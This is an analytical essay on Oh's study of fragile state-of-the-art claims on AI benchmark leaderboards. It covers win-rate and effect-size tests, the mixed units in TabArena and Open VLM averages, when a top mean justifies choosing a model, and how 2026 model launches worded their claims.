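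The leader on TabArena's binary datasets was ahead by about 0.0001 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. It would pass only if the standard deviation were below roughly 0.0005. In *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, strong models often differ by several thousandths on a single dataset, so the leader almost certainly fails here too.

Oh also checked what happens when the leader needs only a bare majority of the tasks instead of a win rate above 0.6:

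| Table | Fail win rate, above 0.6 required | Fail win rate, bare majority required | Fragility rate with a bare majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 33.7% | 14.7% | 35.3% |
| Open VLM | 20.5% | 12.1% | 40.5% |
| LiveBench | 39.5% | 16.3% | 36.3% |
| Open ASR | 34.7% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| VBench | 34.2% | 18.9% | 48.4% |
| TabArena regression | 46.8% | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| TabArena multiclass | 41.6% | 41.6% | 58.9% |
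| TabArena binary | 37.9% | 14.2% | 58.9% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 46.2% | 17.6% | 57.1% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 60.4% | 45.1% | 74.7% |

Oh concludes from this and similar checks that the results don't depend on the exact thresholds. But the fragility rate changes so little mainly because the three tests overlap. With the easier threshold, 224 more leaders pass the win-rate test, but only 50 of them stop being fragile, because the others still fail the effect-size or breakdown-point test. Relaxing all three thresholds together would be a more demanding check.

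On Open ASR and TabArena multiclass, the check can't change anything, because with eight tasks both thresholds require five wins.

Oh also writes in the main text that fragility stays above 50% on all ten benchmarks under lenient thresholds, but in the published figures it is below 50% in four tables at the original thresholds and in five with a bare majority. The appendix gives the correct range, 35% to 75%.

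### Whether "more than half" passes the tests

The headline is correct as a count of pairs. The fragility rate is 52.4% when pairs are weighted equally and 54.0% when tables are. We can also apply Oh's three tests to the headline by treating the ten tables as tasks and 50% as the rival's score. We calculated the figures that follow from the published table.

The claim that more than half of the comparisons are fragile is itself fragile, because it narrowly fails one of the tests. The average rate is 4.0 points above 50%, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points, so the effect size is 0.36, which passes. Three tables must be removed to bring the average down to 50% or less, so the breakdown point is 0.3, which also passes. But the rate is above 50% in only six of the ten tables, a win rate of exactly 0.6, and Oh requires more than 0.6.

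The claim does much worse if each leaderboard counts once. The ten tables come from seven leaderboards, since TabArena supplies three and TSFM-Bench two. Averaging the tables within each leaderboard first gives an overall rate of 50.4%, with three of the seven leaderboards above half. The effect size is then 0.04, and removing TSFM-Bench alone lowers the overall rate to 47.5%, so the claim fails all three tests. The overall rate would also fall below half, to 49.5%, if TSFM-Bench counted only by absolute error.

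"About half" would therefore be a safer summary. Neither way of counting is obviously right, and the choice of leaderboards matters as much as the counting method. Oh sensibly chose actively maintained benchmarks from varied fields, but they aren't a random sample.

A similar problem affects the forecasting tables, which count each of their 18 datasets four times, once per forecast horizon. This makes little difference to the breakdown threshold. A lead is fragile if removing 14 of the 72 tasks (three and a half datasets) ends it, and if we removed whole datasets instead, the limit would be three of the 18. The repetition matters more for Wilcoxon's test, which treats the 72 results as independent and so probably finds too many significant differences.

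### Averages that mix units

The TabArena regression table covers 13 tasks and has an average effect size of 0.28. A lead that came entirely from one dataset would have the same effect size.

The dataset responsible is very probably Miami housing, where models predict sale prices. The regression tasks are scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical size of error in the dataset's own units, and Oh averaged these errors without rescaling them. Strong models have an error of about 0.2 on another housing dataset and about 4,500 on healthcare insurance costs. Erickson and colleagues report best errors of around 7,900 on Miami housing, but a digit seems to be missing. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent designed tuning options for such models, reports errors from about 78,000 to 90,000 on the same data.

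Oh's figures support the larger number. The leader's advantage in this table is 91.2, or 1.41%, which implies a mean error of about 6,470 and a total of about 84,000 over the 13 datasets. The total can be that large only if Miami housing contributes roughly 78,000, or 93% of it. A 1% improvement on Miami housing therefore lowers the total error by about 780, while a perfect model of the other housing dataset would lower it by 0.2.

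Miami housing therefore determines the leader in nearly every pair. The advantage of 91.2 adds up to about 1,190 over the 13 datasets. On healthcare costs, the next largest, the strong models that Erickson and colleagues tested differ by at most about 140. The other results also fit this explanation. If one dataset determined the leader and the other 12 were coin tosses, the leader would win seven of the 13 on average, or 54%. The published average is 60%, and the share varies more from pair to pair than in any other table.

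So in this table, *passing* the effect-size test is probably a sign that one dataset dominates. The 58% fragility rate applies to a raw average of these errors, but TabArena itself ranks models by Elo, as Oh acknowledges. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) lists the five measures TabArena's leaderboard displayed in June 2026, and none is a raw mean of errors.

Open VLM seems to have the same fault. Oh labels its scores as accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, but a lead of 1.92 points that equals 1.05% implies a mean of about 183. At least one of the 29 tasks must therefore use a larger scale. The tasks with larger scales are probably MME and OCRBench, two widely used tests of image understanding with maximum scores of 2,800 and 1,000. A model that scored 2,400 and 900 on these and averaged 70 on the other 27 would have a mean of 179.

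On Open VLM, the mixture of units probably makes leaders look worse on effect size. They win 75% of the tasks on average, the highest figure in the study, but their average effect size is only 0.28. If per-task differences followed a bell curve, that effect size would correspond to a win rate of about 61%. Large differences on one or two tests would explain the mismatch, because they inflate the standard deviation. Some of the 26% of Open VLM leaders that fail on effect size may therefore have a broad advantage that the calculation hides.

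### Weak evidence or different strengths

A failed test can mean that two models are too close to tell apart, or that each is clearly better at different things. Oh acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish between these cases. A low win rate might come from a weak leader, or from tasks where doing better on one means doing worse on another, as when more movement in a generated video makes it less smooth.

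For the first-place lead on MMLU, weak evidence is the better explanation, since the lead is well within chance. Some of TabArena's top entries are also close because they are versions of the same design. Erickson and colleagues listed most models up to three times: with default settings, after tuning, and as a combination of several tuned versions. The top 20 entries in their original ranking included only nine designs, so 15 of the 190 pairs would compare a design with itself. On a dataset of diamond prices, the tuned version of CatBoost had an error of 520.7 and the combined version 520.8. (Oh used a later and longer list, so the exact number of such pairs may differ.)

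Elsewhere on TabArena, models have clearly different strengths. Tschalzev and colleagues took the model with the lowest average error on each dataset and compared it with every other model over repeated splits of the data. If it was significantly better than all of them, they called it irreplaceable on that dataset. Nine of 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one of the 51 datasets. The splits reuse the same data, so the tests probably overstate the certainty somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain all these cases.

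TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 have similar results on the leaderboard's usual measures, but each is irreplaceable on several datasets where the other is not. Even if a comparison between them failed the win-rate or breakdown test, the choice could matter a great deal to someone with data like those.

Conversely, a model can lead a leaderboard without being the best choice for any particular dataset. RealMLP came first on TabArena when the benchmark appeared, but Tschalzev and colleagues found that it was never irreplaceable and was among the best models on only two datasets. It ranked high mainly because it seldom did badly. When the researchers added an imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset, that model took first place by both Elo and average rank. Such a model can still be a good default for someone who doesn't know what data to expect.

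In the original results of Erickson and colleagues, the combined version of RealMLP had the highest Elo rating but the lowest error on just one dataset. The combined version of TabPFNv2 had the lowest error on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, but ranked eleventh by Elo. It ranked this low partly because TabPFNv2 could run on only 33 of the 51 datasets, and the leaderboard filled in the rest with the results of a simple random forest. On those 33, TabPFNv2 led by a large margin. If Oh's tables also include filled-in scores, which seems likely because they have no missing datasets, then some of the failures reflect which datasets a model can run on rather than how well it predicts.

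Erickson and colleagues also found that a combination of all their models outperformed every individual one. This would happen if the models had different strengths, although averaging many predictions can also help by cancelling out errors. The researchers warn that a single ranking wrongly suggests that lower-ranked models are unnecessary.

A failed test leaves the claim that one model is better across tasks unsupported, whatever the cause of the failure. But the cause matters a lot when choosing a model. If two models are practically tied, the reader can choose the cheaper one. If they have different strengths, the reader should look at the scores on the tasks closest to their own.

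### What survives the criticism

The problems with units don't explain the overall result. Without TabArena regression and Open VLM, the fragility rate is 53.0%, slightly higher than before, because one of the two had a high rate and the other a low one.

The breakdown test is the easiest of the three to dispute because it always removes the leader's best tasks. Without it, at least 39% of leaders would still fail on effect size or win rate. This figure counts, for each table, only the failures on whichever of the two tests more leaders fail, so the true share could be higher. If the win-rate test were also relaxed to require only a bare majority of the tasks, at least 31% would still fail.

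TabArena's official ranking suggests that the top models can be close even when they are ranked by Elo instead of raw averages. In the original results, RealMLP led second-placed TabM by 17 Elo points (1569 to 1552), which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 52%. Their confidence intervals overlapped.

In each of the ten tables, at least 39% of leaders fail one or more tests at Oh's thresholds, and at least 35% do with the easier win-rate threshold. If we know only that two models are in the top 20 and that one has the higher mean, the chance that its lead would pass all three tests is roughly even. Judging a particular leader still requires analyzing its per-task scores.

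## When a top average is enough, and how to word the claim

Someone who needs one model for many kinds of work could reasonably skip all these tests and choose the one with the highest mean score. Oh accepts that this is sensible for many applications, and objects only when people claim that a model is superior because it ranks first on average.

### The case for picking the top average

Write *w* with the subscript *i* for the share of a user's work that task *i* makes up, and *v* for what a given score on that task is worth to them. The value of model *m* to this user is

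$$V_m=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,v_i(s_{m,i})$$

The argument for the mean has five premises:

1. The user must choose one model for everything.
2. The user's work has the same mix of tasks as the suite, so each share is 1/*k*.
3. An extra point is worth the same amount, *b*, on every task and at every level.
4. The models cost the same.
5. The models will do as well in the user's work as they did on the suite.

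The value then equals a constant plus *b* times the mean score, so the model with the highest mean is the best choice for this user, even if its win rate is low. On the invented suite, model A gains 18 points on the four tasks where it beats B and loses 8 on the other six, and the user gets the net gain.

Statistical significance matters less here too. Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 3.6 points over GPT-6 Astra on programming tasks could easily be due to chance, but a user who has to pick one and sees no other difference between them should still pick Opus. If the two are in fact equally good, the user loses nothing by doing so. Significance matters more to someone who already uses Astra and would have to pay to switch.

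### Where the premises fail

The mix of tasks can matter a great deal. If a user's work differs from the suite by moving a share *q* of it from some tasks to others, the leader's average advantage shrinks by at most *q* times the range of the per-task differences. The leader is therefore still the best choice if

$$q<\frac{\bar\delta}{\delta_{\max}-\delta_{\min}}$$

For A and B, the limit is 1/17, or about 6%. A user who does task 1 only 4% of the time instead of 10%, and does task 8 that much more often, would do slightly better with B.

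Few users can measure their own mix of tasks this precisely, but they can look at what a suite contains. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has three evaluations of knowledge work and two each of coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis lists its test of legal assignments, Harvey LAB-AA, separately under additional evaluations, so a law firm that relies on the index is relying on tests of other kinds of work.

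Some points also matter more than others. A user who needs at least 60 on every task would have to choose B, because A scores 59 on task 5. Benchmark makers also disagree about which domains matter most. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose domains by their share of the economy, as some broad benchmarks do. Their benchmark has 206 problems from fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That choice makes sense if the aim is to track frontier models, but an estate agent would need an average over different tasks.

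Prices are rarely equal. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 points, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tops the index, but someone with a large volume of routine work could get more for their money from a lower-ranked model.

The premise that the user must choose a single model fails most often, since many people can switch between models. Someone who uses the better of A and B on each task gets an average of

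$$\bar s_A+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(-\delta_i,0)=70+0.8=70.8$$

Adding C to A would gain nothing, so only B is worth having as a second model, even though B and C have the same mean score. The user can get much of the benefit of adding B by using A for task 1 and B for everything else. This gives 70.5, which is more than A gets alone, and the user doesn't have to trust any of the one-point differences on the other tasks.

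Fable 5.2 was first on the index in mid-November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the index's nine evaluations. Astra also led two tests outside the index, scoring 1318 to Fable's 1271 in building interactive 3D scenes and 79 to 75 in robotics. A robotics company has no reason to choose Fable over Astra just because Fable is better at other things.

### One general ability

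There is also a case for relying on the mean even when the user's work doesn't resemble the suite. If a single general ability largely determines how well a model does on every task, an average over almost any varied suite will measure that ability, and the leader should also do well on untested tasks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, with the twelve largest between 0.19 and 0.30, so a plain average would be close to it.

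The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data of the same shape. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic work (carrying out multi-step jobs with tools) and weaker at vision and hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness".

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found a stronger first component in agentic tests. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps). Each benchmark is a task in this report's sense, whereas they use "task" to mean a single problem.

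| Scores analysed | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's benchmarks | about 50% |
| 54 agentic benchmarks, same harness for all models | 73.7% |
| 54 agentic benchmarks, both harnesses | 67.1% |
| 5,896 single problems from those benchmarks, both harnesses | 32.0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude from the drop to 32% that averaging hides independent abilities. It probably does, but it also removes noise. Each model attempted a problem only three times with each harness, whereas a benchmark score averages over about 120 problems, so luck accounts for much more of the variance in single-problem results than in benchmark scores. The drop of 35 percentage points would have been smaller if the models had attempted each problem fifty times. Even so, 32% is well above the roughly 7% that pure noise would give.

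A strong first component also doesn't show that there is one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, developers can only raise a single ability, so a model that improves gets better at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent possibility, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

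The difference matters for untested tasks. In a deep world, a higher average would be evidence of better performance on any task, but in a contingent one it would provide little evidence about a task that no developer had worked on.

### Why tiers are safer than first place

The share of variance that general ability explains depends on which models are in the data. Shi and colleagues chose models from different tiers, from the small GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Epoch AI's data include both GPT-4o mini and GPT-5. When models differ this much in general ability, it explains a large share of the variance in their scores. Two models at the top may have almost the same general ability, and then nearly all the difference between their scores comes from other factors.

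A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that a score is the sum of the benchmark's average, the model's general ability and a remainder particular to that model on that benchmark:

$$s_{m,i}=\mu_i+\lambda g_m+e_{m,i}$$

If the remainders follow a bell curve and general ability explains the same share of variance on every benchmark, we can calculate how often the more able of two models gets the higher score. We measure the gap in their ability in standard deviations across all the models.

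| Gap in general ability | Wins if ability explains 67% | Wins if ability explains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% |

A model two standard deviations ahead will win on nearly every benchmark, and its average is a good guide to almost any task. A model ahead by a tenth of a standard deviation has only slightly better than even odds of winning on each benchmark, even though the same general ability explains 67% of the variance in both cases.

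The models in the study by Shi and colleagues fall into tiers of this kind. After allowing for the benchmark and the harness, they estimated each model's average advantage over Claude Haiku 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 nano was at −0.216, far below the rest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was highest at +0.235. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were at +0.142, +0.140 and +0.129, with standard errors of about 0.02, so all three are well above Haiku but too close together to rank.

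Predicting individual scores gives a similar result. Shi and colleagues hid half of each model's benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of 6.3 points out of 100, compared with 11.7 when they guessed each benchmark's average. General patterns clearly help, but an error of 6.3 points is several times larger than most leads behind state-of-the-art claims. On FinanceAgent, a test of financial research, the typical error was 20 points, so a bank would learn much more from a model's score on that benchmark than from its general level.

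### Matching the words to the tests

A top average can therefore justify choosing a model without justifying the claim that it is better across tasks. The table shows the strongest wording a researcher can use, depending on what they have tested. The last column gives the nearest step on the claim ladder Qiu proposed in August 2026.

| What the researcher has tested | What they can say | Qiu's step |
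|---|---|---|
| One model's scores | "scores 70 on this suite" | Numerical |
| Mean scores of named rivals under the same conditions | "has the highest mean score on this suite" | Comparative |
| A confidence interval for the lead, based on the questions | "would probably lead again with new questions for these tasks" | Comparative |
| Whether that interval is above the smallest difference that matters | "leads by enough to matter for this use" | Comparative |
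| Wins and losses against each rival | "better on most tasks in this suite" | Comparative |
| Removal of tasks, and other aggregation rules | "the lead doesn't depend on a few tasks or on the mean" | Comparative |
| A paired test over tasks that resemble a random sample of a stated kind | "better on average on tasks of this kind" | Generalization |
| A trial in real work | "better for this job" | Problem progress |

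Leaderboards normally stop at Qiu's comparative step. That step covers five different statements, and ranking first on the mean supports only one of them. The table leaves out Qiu's step about the cause of a gain. That step matters in a paper about a new method, where the gain might come from more computing power rather than the method, but a buyer comparing finished models doesn't need it.

A model can pass a later test in the table and fail an earlier one. For example, B is ahead of A on most tasks but does not have the higher mean. Authors therefore have to check each statement they want to make.

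A's maker could make most of these claims about A and C, because A wins on every task. If the ten tasks resemble a random sample of some kind of work, the paired test also supports "better on average on tasks of this kind". Whether a one-point lead matters depends on the user. For A and B, the mean supports only the claim that A has the higher mean on these ten tasks. If each task has thousands of questions, A's maker could add that A would probably have the higher mean again on the same tasks.

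A state-of-the-art claim covers every rival, so A's results against B limit what A's maker can claim. An abstract could accurately say, "A has the highest mean score on this ten-task suite (70, against 69 for B and C). It beats C on all ten tasks and B on four, and its lead over B depends on task 1." Qiu also wants authors to report the test conditions and the statistical uncertainty.

### The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra

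Companies usually claim more than a high average. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra under the heading "A new standard for professional work", in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company also said it believes Astra is the best model in the world for scientists. OpenAI's own results for these two areas included the following:

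| Benchmark | What it tests | OpenAI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Multistep professional work | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research workflows | New high, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra |
| Vals Science Index | Interpreting biological data, experimenting on simulated systems | New high |

The science claim rests on first place in two benchmarks. Winning both is no evidence of a general pattern, since if two models were equally good, one or the other would win both half the time. The nine-point margin is over OpenAI's previous model, and the lead over the nearest competitor may be smaller. Artificial Analysis confirmed that Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science but placed it second to Fable 5.2 on the hard part of CritPt v2, a test of physics reasoning, so a physicist might reasonably prefer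 Fable. These results support the wording "highest score on two science benchmarks and second on a third."

The comparison on professional work has a different problem. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI noted Fable's results leave out nine assignments that used a fallback model. In an invented example, a model averages 50 on 91 of 100 assignments. Depending on the other nine, its mean over all 100 could be anywhere from 45.5 to 54.5. A rival with 55.5 appears to lead by 5.5 points, but the true lead could be as small as 1 or as large as 10. OpenAI was right to disclose the exclusion, and comparing the models only on assignments both completed would remove the doubt. OpenAI also put Astra's cost at 5% of Fable's, which for many users would be a better reason to choose it than the 5.5 points.

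Eight days earlier, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had said that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". Both companies could have been right about science when they wrote, which is one reason to date such claims. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called that model the world's most intelligent and claimed the state of the art in six areas. By mid-November, at least four models ranked above it on the Intelligence Index.

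Some companies claim wins on individual benchmarks instead of a top average. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it claimed state-of-the-art results on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is closer to "better across tasks" than a top average is, and anyone with the results can check it by counting the wins. But Anthropic chose the benchmarks, so the count doesn't support a claim about tasks in general.

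### What authors, reviewers and organizers could do

Oh and Qiu both address their proposals to several groups, because authors don't set the standards alone.

| | Oh | Qiu |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Choose words that fit the evidence, and report win rates and effect sizes with the mean | Check that the gain is larger than run-to-run variation and that rivals had the same data, computing power and tuning |
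| Reviewers | Ask whether the wording matches the reported statistics, and reconsider routine requests for more baselines | Don't mistake the lack of a top score for a lack of novelty, and ask for stronger evidence behind broad claims |
| Leaderboards | Show win rates or confidence intervals beside the mean | Keep some tests hidden, separate entries with different resources, and show the worst results as well as the average |
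| Conferences | Add a question about wording to reviewer guidelines and submission checklists | Tell reviewers that a contribution can lie in the problem, the data or the evaluation |

Oh stresses that none of this requires new experiments, which is true of weakening a claim and of counting wins when the per-task scores are available. But supporting a stronger claim can require a lot of work, such as running rival models under matched conditions or collecting new tasks.

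Some rankings already come with warnings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the Arena leaderboard, warns that gaps within the margin of error count as ties and that the votes reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability. In the week of GPT-6.2's release, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, seven more than another version of Gemini 4. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh there but first on the Intelligence Index, so a reader who saw both rankings would have good reason to ask what each one measures.

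The two precedents Oh takes from medicine are CONSORT and GRADE. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting how a randomized trial was run. Under GRADE, a panel rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of its recommendation, so it can recommend a treatment and still say that the evidence for it is weak. For benchmarks, CONSORT's equivalent would be a rule to publish per-task scores, and GRADE's would be a scale of wording like the one above.

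Oh writes that both frameworks improved practice but gives no figures. The evidence on CONSORT is moderately encouraging. In a 2012 review, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues compared trials in journals that endorsed the checklist with trials in journals that didn't. Trials in the endorsing journals were reported more completely on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant, and those journals may already have been more careful.

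Better disclosure also doesn't guarantee modest conclusions. In 2010, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues examined 72 trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome. In 58% of them, the abstract's conclusion still put a favourable spin on the treatment. A rule for AI conferences would therefore have to cover the wording of claims. If conferences only required more statistics, authors could report a win rate of 0.4 in an appendix and keep "state of the art" in the abstract.

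### Objections to changing the wording

Experienced researchers already know that leaderboards are noisy, but a new rule could still help other readers. A sociologist or a company choosing a tool may not know how much to discount the phrase. This is a better argument for the rule than Oh's. Oh partly agrees that researchers already know about the problem, since Demšar was calling for proper comparisons in 2006, but argues that the knowledge hasn't changed how people write. Oh's own counts are less clear on this, since the phrase became less common at ACL and CVPR but not at ICML or NeurIPS.

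Individual authors may also be at a disadvantage if they word their claims carefully. If reviewers reward bold claims, an author who writes "highest mean score on this suite" competes with others who call the same kind of result "state of the art". Oh concludes that conferences have to change the rules for everyone at once. This is plausible, but Oh doesn't measure how much the phrase "state of the art" helps a paper. Someone could compare acceptance rates for papers with and without the phrase at conferences that publish rejected submissions. However, papers with better results probably use it more often, which would make its effect hard to isolate.

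Oh acknowledges that any new phrase may take on the old meaning, so that readers come to understand "ranks first on this benchmark" as "best". Oh suggests adding numbers, which should help because "first on average, with four wins in ten against B" is hard to read as broad superiority. But numbers can mislead too. FQT, the deliberately useless method, won on all 20 datasets in its mock report because its inventors had picked them. A win count therefore needs a sentence on who chose the tasks and when.

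Conference rules also don't apply to companies' launch pages, where many people see these claims. Leaderboards may have more influence there, because companies quote them. If a leaderboard printed "first by mean, ahead on five of nine evaluations" beside a model's name, a company could still quote only the first half, but readers could look up the rest.
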